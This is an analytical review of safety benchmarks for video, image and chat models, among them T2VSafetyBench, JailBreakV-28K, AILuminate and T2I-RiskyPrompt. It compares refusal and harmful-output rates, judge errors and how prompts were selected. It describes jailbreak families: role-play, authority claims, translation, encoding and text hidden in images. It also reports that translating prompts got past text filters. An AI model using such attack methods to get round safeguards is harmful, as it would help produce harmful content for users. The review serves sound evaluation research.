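Some of the low rates in T2VSafetyBench, like Show-o's in the *UniSAFE* tests, occurred because the generator could not depict the scene. Open-Sora-Plan scored 0.0% on copyright because it could not draw clear trademarks, according to Miao and colleagues, and many of its public figures were unrecognisable. All nine generators had fairly low rates on discrimination, from 2.6% to 30.0% as measured with GPT-4o. Generators in 2024 could show clear, simple actions but struggled with anything more abstract, and Miao and colleagues do not credit any safeguard for the low discrimination rates.

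T2VSafetyBench reports one rate per category, which merges refusals with failed attempts. Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, recorded them separately for seven video generators on 780 prompts. If both of their figures are shares of all prompts, then

harmful rate = share of requests not refused × harmful share of the resulting videos

VideoCrafter2, an open model, refused no requests, and 24% of its videos were harmful. Amazon's Nova Reel accepted 37% of the requests and produced harmful videos for 10% of all requests, so about 27% of the videos it made were harmful. Nova Reel's lower overall rate came from its refusals, since the videos the two models made were about equally likely to be harmful. The comparison is rough because the requests Nova Reel accepted were not a random selection.

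In T2VSafetyBench, where Open-Sora-Plan had to create the whole scene from text, it had a lower unsafe rate than Kling and Gen-3. In *SafeGen-Bench*, which supplies a first frame with each prompt, its average unsafety score was 33.6, higher than Kling's 24.7 and Gen-3 Turbo's 17.1. The two tests use different prompts and scoring scales, but the reversal is what one would expect if Open-Sora-Plan's low rate in T2VSafetyBench reflected poor drawing, because a first frame provides part of the scene.

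A generator's weak understanding of prompts also changes the effect of altering them. In the earlier version of T2VSafetyBench, pornography prompts written by GPT-4 produced unsafe videos from Open-Sora 81.3% of the time, compared with 28.6% to 38.5% for the attack-made prompts. Open-Sora has no filter to evade, and it could not make sense of the garbled wording. Pika does have a text filter, and the attack-made prompts raised its rate from 6.3% to between 28.6% and 50.0%. The percentages fit groups of only 13 to 16 prompts. Potter and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test. When they disguised the harmful intent of their requests, the rate of harmful output fell by 19 to 27 percentage points for all four open models. It rose slightly for Nova Reel, from 8% to 11%, because Nova Reel refused far fewer of the disguised requests.

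### Does greater ability make a generator less safe?

Miao and colleagues also claim a trade-off between usability and safety, arguing that the risks are likely to surge as generators improve. Their main evidence is that Pika, Ying and Vidu, which they consider the best at continuous movement and transformations, had higher rates in the sequence categories than the other commercial models.

A generator plausibly has to reach some level of ability before it can produce certain harms, but the results do not establish a trade-off beyond that. Open-Sora had the highest rates in the sequence categories, averaging 65.9% by the volunteers' count, although Miao and colleagues describe its comprehension as weak. It also had no filters. In the earlier version, where the claim first appeared, the same release of Open-Sora scored 3.7% on temporal risk and Pika scored 81.3%. That contrast was the original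 case for the trade-off, and it disappeared after the researchers changed the prompts and split the category into three.

Kling and Gen-3 also had low rates in the sequence categories, although *SafeGen-Bench* describes Kling 1.0 and Gen-3 Turbo as state of the art on existing tests of video quality. This is hard to square with Miao and colleagues' claim that such models have low rates because their generative ability is weaker. Their results table has no separate measure of ability, so its only evidence that a model is weak is the low rate that weakness is supposed to explain.

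*SafeGen-Bench* does score quality and safety separately, and it also reports a trade-off. Of five models, CogVideoX had the highest quality score (66.8) and the highest unsafety score (44.5), while Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest of both (46.9 and 17.1). But the quality score measures how well the video follows the harmful prompt, so a model that leaves out the violent act loses quality points. This builds part of the trade-off into the measurement. Even so, Kling was an exception, with better quality than the open model I2VGen-XL and a lower unsafety score.

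A fairer test would measure ability on harmless prompts and compare generators that refuse nothing. This is possible for four open models, because Potter and colleagues measured how accurately each one depicted the content of a set of ordinary prompts.

| Generator | Refused | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 0% | 35.7% | 24% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0% | 37.1% | 33% |
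| CogVideoX-5B | 0% | 37.8% | 36% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0% | 49.0% | 33% |
| Pika | 3% | 63.0% | 40% |
| Luma | 25% | 67.6% | 17% |

Of the four models that never refused, the least accurate had the lowest harmful rate, which fits the idea that a generator needs a minimum level of ability to produce harmful video. Vchitect-2.0 was much more accurate than OpenSora 1.2 but no more harmful. Pika and Luma, the two most accurate models, differed more in harmful rate than any two of the open models did, and refusals explain only part of that difference. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that once a generator can draw the scene, its developer's choices affect its harmful rate more than further gains in ability do.

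### Reuse of the set, and newer generators

Miao and colleagues planned to release the attack-made prompts only on request and for research. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) worked with a release that mixed plain and altered prompts, which made it unsuitable for comparing attack methods directly. For *Two Frames Matter*, they kept only unique prompts in natural language, then drew 50 at random from each of the 14 categories, 700 in all. This removes the garbled prompts, but an altered prompt that reads like ordinary English could still pass.

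Separating the two kinds of prompt is useful because altered prompts raise the rate of a filtered system and lower that of a weak, unfiltered one. A single average over the mixture can make those two systems look more alike than they are. Anyone testing a new attack also needs plain base requests, because otherwise the starting rate already includes the effect of someone else's attack. Labeling each prompt with its source would have let users separate the two kinds.

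Researchers also use the set to measure defences. Zou and colleagues ran it on six video generators to test a program that rewrites risky prompts before generation, and report an average reduction in attack success rate of 52.44%. Researchers have reused the set's categories more widely than its prompts. *SafeGen-Bench*, *VMDT* and the streaming study by Cao and colleagues all drew on the categories for their own tests, which is partly why these tests agree on which harms to cover.

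The percentages describe generators from 2024. OpenAI has since released Sora 2, which produces sound as well as pictures. *VPA-Guard* (2026), a study of attacks through the start image, tested Kling 2.6, which generates voices along with the video and is a successor to the Kling in T2VSafetyBench. A judge that looks at one frame per second, without sound, would not detect a threat or slur that a character speaks.

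## Requests wrapped in jailbreak templates: JailBreakV-28K and the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

Miao and colleagues had to collect or generate each prompt in T2VSafetyBench. A set built with jailbreak templates grows by multiplication instead:

number of tests = base requests × templates × images paired with each text

JailBreakV-28K, a test set from 2024, is built from 2,000 requests, 78 templates and four images. Combining them in every possible way would give 624,000 tests, but the set contains only a small part of these. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2025, multiplies requests in the same way. Unlike JailBreakV-28K, it also scores every system on the same requests without any attack. Both sets test models that answer in text, so their results carry over to image and video generators only under certain conditions.

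### Families of template

Role-play templates give the model a character or a fictional scene in which the request seems to belong. Templates that claim authority present the user as someone entitled to an answer. Translation and encoding put the request into another language or a cipher without changing its meaning. If a model accepts images, an attacker can also write the request in an image instead of in the text prompt. Only role-play and claims of authority are strictly templates, since the other methods change the form of the request itself, but testers usually run all of them together.

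Researchers classify jailbreaks in different ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks that fit in a single message into four categories: small changes to the wording, encoding, open framing such as role-play, and splitting or reordering the request. It also requires every prompt to belong to exactly one category. Without such a rule, a tester can collect dozens of variants of a famous role-play template and a handful of encodings, and the resulting success rate will mostly reflect role-play.

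### JailBreakV-28K

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attacks that work on language models also work on models that read both images and text. It starts with RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 base requests in 16 categories. Five of the set's eight sources are existing collections, including AdvBench and BeaverTails. The other three, which supplied about 48.5% of the set, are requests that the team wrote or revised by hand, badly worded questions that a GPT model rewrote, and new requests that a GPT model wrote for categories that had few.

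A program rejected new requests that were too close in meaning to existing ones, to stop the model from repeating itself. The team kept generating and filtering requests until hardly any new ones got through. By their measure, the average similarity between requests is 0.12 in RedTeam-2K and 0.33 in AdvBench, where lower means more varied. Many of the categories, such as malware, fraud and unlicensed legal advice, call for a written answer and have no obvious equivalent as an image.

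Luo and colleagues then turned these requests into 89,940 jailbreak prompts, using 78 publicly shared templates, text strings optimised by a search program, 40 persuasion techniques, and two methods that hide the request behind veiled wording or indirect reasoning. They ran all the prompts on eight language models, had the safety classifier Llama Guard judge the answers, and kept the 5,000 prompts that worked on the most models. They paired each one with four images (a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a generated picture on the topic of the request), which made 20,000 text-based tests. The remaining 8,000 tests put the harmful content into the image, as written words, a generated picture, or both.

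The next table gives the published success rates, averaged over the ten open models tested. The numbers of texts in the first three rows are inferred from the percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if the groups are about these sizes.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and optimised strings | 4,584 texts × 4 images | 58.1% |
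| Persuasive rewording | 342 texts × 4 images | 34.1% |
| Veiled wording or indirect reasoning | 74 texts × 4 images | 59.2% |
| Generated picture with written words | 2,000 | 19.5% |
| Written words alone, first method | 2,000 | 14.9% |
| Written words alone, second method (FigStep) | 2,000 | 11.6% |
| Generated picture alone | 2,000 | 6.5% |

All the text-based tests together average 56.5%. Luo and colleagues give 50.5% in their discussion, but only 56.5% is consistent with their overall rate of 44%.

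JailBreakV-28K concludes that text-based attacks are more effective than image-based ones, but the comparison favours the text-based attacks because their prompts are the best 5,000 of nearly 90,000, while the image-based tests had no such selection. Llama Guard also judged both the selection round and the final results, so a prompt whose harmless answers tended to be wrongly flagged could pass selection and then be counted as a success again. The 56.5% success rate therefore describes attacks already known to work, and an ordinary template from the original pool would probably do worse.

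JailBreakV-28K's other main claim is that models which read images inherit the weaknesses of the language model inside them. The results support this well for some models. The language model phi-2 failed on 50.6% of the 5,000 prompts without an image, and Bunny, which is built on it, failed on about 48% with an image. But LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B failed on about 61% and 29%, although both contain the language model Vicuna-7B, which failed on 92.7%. Differences in training or design between those two models therefore mattered a great deal.

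### Why 28,000 tests are not 28,000 observations

The JailBreakV-28K tests are not independent, because they reuse the same parts. This makes a success rate measured on them less precise than one from the same number of independent tests. With 20,000 independent tests, a success rate of 56.5% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way.

The plainest repetition is the fourfold pairing with images. Average success rates ranged only from 54.3% with an unrelated photograph to 57.6% with a generated picture, so the second, third and fourth run of a text probably added little that the first had not shown. The templates are a less visible kind of repetition. If a model has learned to recognise one of them, it is likely to refuse most of the requests inside it, and if the template works, it is likely to work for many requests. Statisticians estimate the loss with

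effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tests, m is the number in each group that shares a template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that all 4,584 prompts in the first row of the table came from the 78 templates, about 59 from each, and that ρ were 0.2. The prompts would then carry as much information as 365 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about five points. The value of ρ is invented for illustration, since the published results are not broken down by template. The base requests repeat too, because 5,000 text prompts and 8,000 image-based tests all derive from the same 2,000.

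The one benefit of repeating each text with all four images is that Luo and colleagues could compare the images while holding the text constant. Their finding that the choice of image hardly matters is the best supported in the paper. They did not also compare each request with and without a template. They report no rate of harmful answers for the 2,000 base requests in plain words, so their results don't show how many of the harmful answers needed a template.

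### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons' benchmark supplies that missing rate. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, ran each system on a set of base requests, applied every attack tactic to every request, ran the system again, and reported the difference:

resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

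The safe rate is the share of responses that the judge does not count as harmful, so the gap also equals the rise in the attack success rate.

The text-only half starts from 1,200 requests in 12 categories. The published results list tactics numbered up to 19, which would give 22,800 attack prompts for each system. The image-plus-text half starts from 400 requests, made by pairing each of 200 images with two short texts. The text and image in each request are harmless separately but hazardous together. For example, one request pairs a picture of a bleach container with a question about drinking it.

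| | Text only | Image plus text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39 | 5 |
| Attack tactics | apparently 19 | 2 |
| Safe rate on plain requests | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Safe rate under attack | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Average drop, in percentage points | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| Systems that fell by at least one grade | 35 | 3 |

The grades run from "poor" to "excellent" and compare each system's rate of harmful responses with a reference system's. All 39 text-only systems gave safe responses less often under attack, and six fell by two grades. One of the five image-plus-text systems scored better under attack than without it.

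The larger average drop for image-plus-text systems is weak evidence that they are easier to jailbreak. The two halves of the benchmark use different requests, categories and tactics. The average also covers only ten combinations, from two tactics tested on five systems. One tactic drew harmful responses every time from one system and never from another. If the first system's safe rate on plain requests was typical, that combination alone accounts for about eight points of the 25.3-point average drop.

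The text-only average also depends on which tactics are included. Two tactics had a large effect and the weakest had almost none, but all count equally, so adding weak tactics would shrink the gap without making any system safer. The effect also varied by category and was smallest for sexual content, a central concern with image generators, where the share of safe responses fell from 59.3% to 52.9%. The systems already gave harmful responses to about four in ten of those requests when they were worded plainly, so the tactics had less room to lower that share.

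Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models, skipped any that failed to run, and published the results without naming the models. They kept the attacks secret and described them privately to the systems' owners. Secrecy makes it harder to misuse the attacks or train a model to recognise them, but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tactics resemble those in actual use.

### What the paired comparison isolates

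Suppose two systems each give safe answers to 60% of attack prompts, but the first gives safe answers to 95% of the plain requests and the second to 62%. The templates lowered the first system's rate by 35 percentage points and the second's by only 2. A success rate under attack can't show this difference, because it combines the effect of the template with how often the system answers plain requests unsafely. The paired design separates the two. It also removes the effect of an unusually mild or harsh set of base requests, since the same requests are used with and without templates.

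The comparison works only if the judge is equally accurate on responses with and without the attacks. Using the same judge for both doesn't guarantee this, although MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the single judge as the feature that isolates the impact of the attacks. Goel and colleagues measured the text-only judge's errors on 921 labelled items, which they had run through all the attack techniques. The judge passed 17.1% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones as harmful.

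A judge with those error rates could never report a safe rate above 70.3%, even for a system that never gave a harmful response. Yet the 39 systems averaged 79.9% on plain requests. The judge must therefore have flagged fewer safe responses there than it did on the labelled items, and part of the measured drop may come from the judge. A rough correction shows how large that part could be. If s is the true share of safe responses, then

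reported safe rate = s × (1 − 0.297) + (1 − s) × 0.171

Setting the reported rate to 60.1% gives a value for s of about 81%, close to the uncorrected score on plain requests. The drop of 19.8 points is therefore a loose estimate. The attacks may still have worked, because the score on plain requests would need its own correction, probably upwards. Goel and colleagues report lower error rates for the image-plus-text judge, 5.5% and 9.0%, but they measured them only on plain requests.

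MLCommons has since drawn a similar conclusion. Maple and colleagues, who include many of the people behind v0.5, wrote in February 2026 that without an analysis of the judge's errors for each type of attack, the results could not support strong claims about a system's robustness. Their paper describes the four families and a testing method but gives no new scores, and MLCommons (2026) said in announcing it that it was not a benchmark release. Goel and colleagues had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026 MLCommons still gave the October figures on the benchmark's page and listed text-to-image models among its planned extensions.

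Future scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Version 0.5 includes attacks that switch languages, but Maple and colleagues leave such attacks out of their method, so a system could gain several points between versions because the list of tactics changed.

The pairing also does not explain some safe responses. An attack may confuse a system so much that it gives an irrelevant answer, which counts as safe even though the system refused nothing. Goel and colleagues mention this as one reason a system might score better under attack. Image and video generators often give such irrelevant answers.

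### When templates carry over to generators

A chat model can treat "answer in character" as a command that competes with its training to refuse. A diffusion model on its own processes the prompt only through a text encoder, which converts it into numbers that guide the image, so a template only adds things to depict. Accordingly, most of the text-to-image attacks that Liu and colleagues list under prompt engineering replace or reword the risky part of the request. One does add unrelated text, but to weaken the filter.

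*SafeGen-Bench*, which tests video generators, left out complex templates like those in JailBreakV-28K because the generators followed instructions too poorly. It tried two simpler attacks on three open models. One translated the prompt into another language. The other used a program to search for a substitute prompt that the text encoder would represent as similar to the original with more of the harmful concept added. The quality score fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the unsafety score also fell in 10 of 12.

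Translation did help prompts get past a text filter. In the self-harm category, the filter caught 35% of the original prompts and 9% of the translated ones. An attacker facing both a filter and a generator has to weigh that gain against the loss in video unsafety. The last two columns below show each unsafety score multiplied by the share of prompts that got past the filter. This assumes that blocked prompts would have led to videos of average unsafety.

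| Generator | Unsafety, original | Unsafety, translated | Original, with filter | Translated, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora-Plan | 36.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 34.3 |
| I2VGen-XL | 37.2 | 28.8 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| CogVideoX | 70.8 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 29.1 |

Translating the prompts helped the attack against Open-Sora-Plan, which handled the translated prompts about as well as the originals, but hurt it against CogVideoX, which did not. The filter caught none of the misinformation prompts in any form, so altering them gave an attacker no advantage. Each category has only about 40 prompts, and the models date from around 2024. A newer generator that handles more languages and longer prompts would lose less of a prompt's meaning in translation, so the same attack could become more effective as generators improve.

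Templates matter again when a chat model reads the request first. If the chat model passes a description to a separate diffusion model, the template only has to get the chat model to write a harmful description. The template need not reach the diffusion model, where it could clutter the picture. If a single network produces both words and images, the same model reads the template and draws the image, but its ability to follow instructions makes the template less likely to confuse it.

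*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading chat models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Every weakness they found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed. A template's success on one chat model is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, even among models released at about the same time.

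Results also depend on the language of the request. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models in US English and Mexican Spanish, using 363 scenarios with and without images, and reports that the models' vulnerability differed between the two languages. Its 52,272 harm ratings cover only those 363 scenarios, with 144 ratings each, so the same caution about sample size applies as for JailBreakV-28K.

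Both JailBreakV-28K and AILuminate score a model's reply to a single message, so neither covers longer conversations. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models both ways and found that attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.4% in longer conversations, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 34.7 points, so single-message tests can underestimate or overestimate how often attacks succeed in longer conversations.

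The models in these tests answered in text. When a chat model generates images, filters can still block the request or the image even if a template gets past the model itself. If filters do most of the blocking, as the system-level refusals of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in the *UniSAFE* tests suggest, such a template may have little effect on how often harmful images are produced. To measure this, a test would have to send the same requests, plain and wrapped, to a chat model that generates images and record which layer blocked each one.

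## Keeping only the prompts that produced a harmful image: T2I-RiskyPrompt

Luo and colleagues filled most of JailBreakV-28K with prompts that had already worked on language models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, applied a similar rule to image generators. They ran each candidate prompt on two image models and kept it only if people saw the intended harm in the pictures. This removes prompts that would never work, but it also limits the test set to prompts for images that those two models could draw and did not suppress.

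### From 12,251 prompts to 6,432

Zhang and colleagues defined six risk categories, with 14 subcategories, based on the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies. They then collected 12,251 prompts in three ways. For sexual, violent and disturbing content, they reused prompts from existing sets, including I2P and T2VSafetyBench. For copyright, they showed GPT-4o pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies, and had it write roughly five prompts for each. For illegal activities, GPT-4o listed visual elements associated with a crime and combined them at random.

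Second, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt as a specific scene of at most 70 tokens (words or parts of words) that emphasised the category of risk. It refused to rewrite the pornographic prompts, so the researchers trained an open model, Llama 3, on GPT-4o's rewrites from the other categories and used it for those prompts. Third, a program discarded prompts that were too close in meaning to another prompt. Fourth, GPT-4o sorted the prompts into subcategories, and people checked its choices.

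In the fifth step, the researchers made two images from each prompt with each of two reference models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. People discarded the prompts whose images lacked the intended harmful element. This check and the similarity filter together removed 5,819 prompts, nearly half. In the last step, people recorded which visual elements made the remaining images risky. The finished set has 6,432 prompts and 20,792 risky images. On average, 3.2 of the four images per prompt were risky, so most prompts produced more than one.

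The polishing made the prompts unusually predictable. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is 86, while the five older sets in the paper's comparison range from 1,891 to 3,143. Zhang and colleagues treat the low figure as a sign of clarity. It also suggests that the prompts differ from what users type, since I2P, whose prompts users wrote, has a perplexity of 2,587.

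### Risk ratios for eight generators

Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models, including the two reference models. They made two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if a judge flagged either one:

risk ratio = prompts with at least one risky image out of two / all prompts

This gives a higher figure than counting single images. If each image had an independent 60% chance of being risky, the risk ratio would be 1 − 0.4² = 84%.

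The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads images. It received the written reason for each prompt and answered whether the new image contained the elements described there. It recognised 91.8% of risky images this way, compared with 71.0% with only a general definition of the category. For illegal trade, the figure rose from 2.4% to 86.0%, probably because a discreet exchange of cash is hard to recognise as illegal without a description of what to look for. These percentages cover only risky images, and a judge that always answered yes would score 100%, so the risk ratios could still include many false alarms.

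The table gives the risk ratios in per cent, with the models in the paper's order from weakest to strongest.

| Subcategory | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | PixArt | SDXL | FLUX (reference) | CogView4 | Stable Diffusion 3 (reference) | Janus-Pro | HiDream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98 | 21 | 71 | 96 | 76 | 83 | 97 | 78 |
| Borderline pornography | 92 | 60 | 66 | 96 | 83 | 88 | 97 | 88 |
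| Weapons and conflict | 85 | 93 | 83 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Blood | 68 | 91 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 93 | 87 | 95 |
| Terrifying content | 85 | 95 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 90 |
| Other disturbing content | 79 | 93 | 82 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 83 |
| Drug crimes | 74 | 83 | 81 | 91 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Illegal trade | 53 | 89 | 71 | 79 | 83 | 92 | 55 | 80 |
| Theft and robbery | 73 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 91 | 93 | 96 |
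| Other illegal content | 64 | 69 | 82 | 82 | 87 | 92 | 81 | 89 |
| Logos | 74 | 53 | 82 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 91 | 97 |
| Cartoon characters | 83 | 82 | 94 | 88 | 85 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| Political figures | 91 | 83 | 92 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 83 | 95 |
| Political metaphor | 89 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 88 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Average | 79 | 77 | 82 | 89 | 88 | 92 | 89 | 90 |

PixArt's 21% for explicit pornography stands out. Its images often contradicted clear instructions, and Zhang and colleagues infer that its developers built in some suppression. They found milder signs of this in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, but none in other categories. PixArt's low figure for logos may only reflect limited ability, since logos often require legible lettering.

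Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to carry greater risk, but their comparison with the five older test sets casts doubt on this. They made one image per prompt and used two standard image classifiers to score sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images 69.0% of the time, HiDream 76.5% and FLUX 75.8%. Averaged over the older sets, the rates were 48.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 41.9% for HiDream and 38.9% for FLUX, the lowest of all eight models. Two of the older sets came from Lexica and so favour early versions of Stable Diffusion. But on each of the other three, Stable Diffusion 1.4 still had a higher rate than FLUX, and it had a higher rate than HiDream on two and practically tied with it on the third.

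FLUX's rise of 37 percentage points is probably partly due to its use in choosing the prompts. HiDream and CogView4 weren't used to choose them and rose by nearly as much, so the polished wording may matter too. Newer models generally follow detailed sentences better.

### Defences and filters

T2I-RiskyPrompt also uses the same prompts to test nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some steer each image away from listed words, some edit the part of the model that links words to pictures, and some retrain the model. No method worked well in every category. SPEED, an editing method, cut the risk ratio for political figures from 91.4% to 20.1%, but left cartoon characters at 85.4%, slightly above the 82.6% without any defence. Retraining handled several kinds of harm at once better than the other approaches, but could make ordinary pictures worse. MACE, one of the strongest defences, lowered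 a score for how well harmless images match their prompts from 31.0 to 25.1.

A filter based on a list of forbidden keywords lowered the average risk ratio from 79.0% to 11.9%, and a prompt classifier lowered it to 17.0%. Two image classifiers lowered it only to 51.0% and 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images.

The comparison strongly favours the text filters. Zhang and colleagues built the keyword list from the test prompts themselves, taking the most frequent risky words in most subcategories and every name in the prompts about logos, cartoon characters and political figures. They had also told GPT-4o to emphasise the category of risk when polishing the prompts. Mildly worded prompts like those in I2P are much harder for a text filter to catch. The image classifiers also had narrower purposes. One, which detects sexual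 content, reduced explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% but left weapons and conflict almost unchanged.

### What selection by a reference model gains and costs

The image check makes a harmless result easier to interpret. When a generator produces nothing harmful from an unchecked prompt, the reason may be a safeguard, vague wording, or a scene that no model can draw. If FLUX has already produced the intended harmful image from the prompt, the scene can be drawn and the wording is probably clear enough, though the tested model may still be too weak to draw it.

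This filter removes every prompt that the reference models failed to draw or had learned to avoid, which can distort the result for a newer model. Suppose that testers collect 1,000 prompts, 600 for violent scenes and 400 for forged documents with readable text. They keep a prompt if either of two reference models produces the intended harm. Both models draw people well and lettering badly, so 480 violent scenes remain but only 20 forgeries.

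A newer model can render legible text in its images, and its developer has trained it to avoid violence. It produces harmful images for 20% of the violent prompts and 80% of the forgery prompts, and these rates are the same for the prompts the testers kept and the ones they discarded.

| | Violent scenes | Forged documents | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
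| Harmful results from these | 120 | 320 | 440 (44.0%) |
| Prompts kept | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Harmful results from these | 96 | 16 | 112 (22.4%) |

The kept set makes the newer model look half as risky as the collected set does. If the developer had suppressed forgeries and neglected violence, the two percentages would swap, and the error would go the other way. The newer model would produce harm for 56.0% of the collected prompts and 77.6% of the kept ones. (The collected set is not a neutral standard either, because the testers chose its mix.)

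T2I-RiskyPrompt's written reasons have a similar limitation, because they describe harm as it appeared in images from the two reference models. If another generator depicts the same crime differently, the judge may not find the listed elements and will then count the image as safe.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 prompts for images that are harmful because of their use, such as fabricated records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. The set includes every prompt that at least four of five human reviewers approved, whether or not any model could draw it. Eleven current generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. Three models scored each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it realised the intended harm. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, but its images had the highest average score, 4.93. Wan 2.7 Image refused least often, had the lowest average score,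 3.68, and followed its prompts least faithfully. Because the prompts were selected without an image check, a low harm score can again reflect weak drawing, but Zhu and colleagues measured prompt-following separately so that readers can see this.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in tests of language models. The researchers used 18 reference models in turn, each time removing the questions that were easy for that model. The ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of reference, and models built on the same base as the reference did disproportionately badly. Human annotators also disagreed more often on the questions that remained.

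Selecting prompts with a reference model does not necessarily spoil a test, though. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), subsets of questions selected with one family of models also helped distinguish between other models on all six benchmarks tested. Those questions were chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, whereas T2I-RiskyPrompt keeps prompts on which the reference models fail.

### Six-CD: at least four harmful images out of five

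Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, set a stricter rule. They built their set to test methods that edit an image model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. For each prompt, they made several images from different random starting points and defined the prompt's effectiveness as

effectiveness = harmful images / images generated

Classifiers, not people, judged which images were harmful. Prompts that scored at least four out of five went into two "high-effectiveness" subsets, one with 991 prompts for violence and similar harms and the other with 1,539 for nudity. Ren and colleagues also offer the full sets of 6,326 and 4,518 prompts, so this threshold applies to only part of Six-CD.

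They argue that testing a removal method on a prompt that rarely produces harmful images wastes computation, because most of the images would have been harmless without the method. The shortcut seems sound for comparing removal methods on one model, since results on the small subsets and the full sets were closely correlated (0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity).

Some prompts pass such a rule by luck. If p is the chance that one image is harmful, the chance of getting at least four out of five is

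5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For a prompt with p = 0.5, this comes to about 19%. Those that pass would enter the set with an apparent effectiveness of 80% or more, and would probably do worse in a second run. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect in rankings of language models, where sorting by a noisy score selects for luck as well as ability. When Ren and colleagues tested Six-CD's harm subset on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifiers flagged 76.8% of the images, although every prompt had scored at least 80% during selection. T2I-RiskyPrompt would not show such a drop for its reference models, because the researchers reused the random starting points from the selection step. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX probably produced much the same images again, including those that were harmful by chance.

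Six-CD also shows that a selected set of prompts can give very different results on another model. Its nudity subset produced flagged images 81.0% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 17.4% with Stable Diffusion 3. Yet Stable Diffusion 3 had a risk ratio of 83.4% for explicit pornography on T2I-RiskyPrompt, whose prompts were selected partly by testing them on that model. The two Stable Diffusion 3 figures are not directly comparable, since T2I-RiskyPrompt counts the better of two attempts and uses a different judge. Even so, Stable Diffusion 3 would appear to produce such images rarely or usually depending on which of the two benchmarks was used.

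### Severity and cases near the boundary

T2I-RiskyPrompt records whether a picture contains a listed element, which may be fairly harmless. Its category for political figures includes official portraits, and its category for blood includes surgery. A portrait of a president therefore counts toward the average risk ratio in the same way as a picture of a mutilated body.

In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) criticize five other test sets, including I2P and Six-CD, for recording which risks a prompt carries and how often it leads to harm, but not how severe the harm is. They add that the sets lack graded cases near the boundary of what a policy allows. Six-CD does include harmless prompts, but they are ordinary captions or harmful prompts with the forbidden part deleted. The same criticisms apply to T2I-RiskyPrompt, except that it separates explicit from borderline pornography.

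Near-boundary prompts show where a system starts refusing, and the harmless ones can reveal over-refusal. Wang and colleagues include such prompts in RevGen, a set of 10,000 that a model wrote from real photographs and other images. Some of these near-boundary prompts describe characters that merely resemble a protected one. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) instead pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones about the same situation, such as martial-arts training, and measures how similar the prompts in each pair are.

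RevGen grades sexual content and gore from 0 to 5, but its gore scale does not consistently track severity. Level 2 covers stabbing and torture without blood, while level 3 covers a dark atmosphere or a dangerous object that nobody is using. The final scoring also reduces each image to safe or unsafe, counting a bloodless assault as safe and any visible blood as unsafe.

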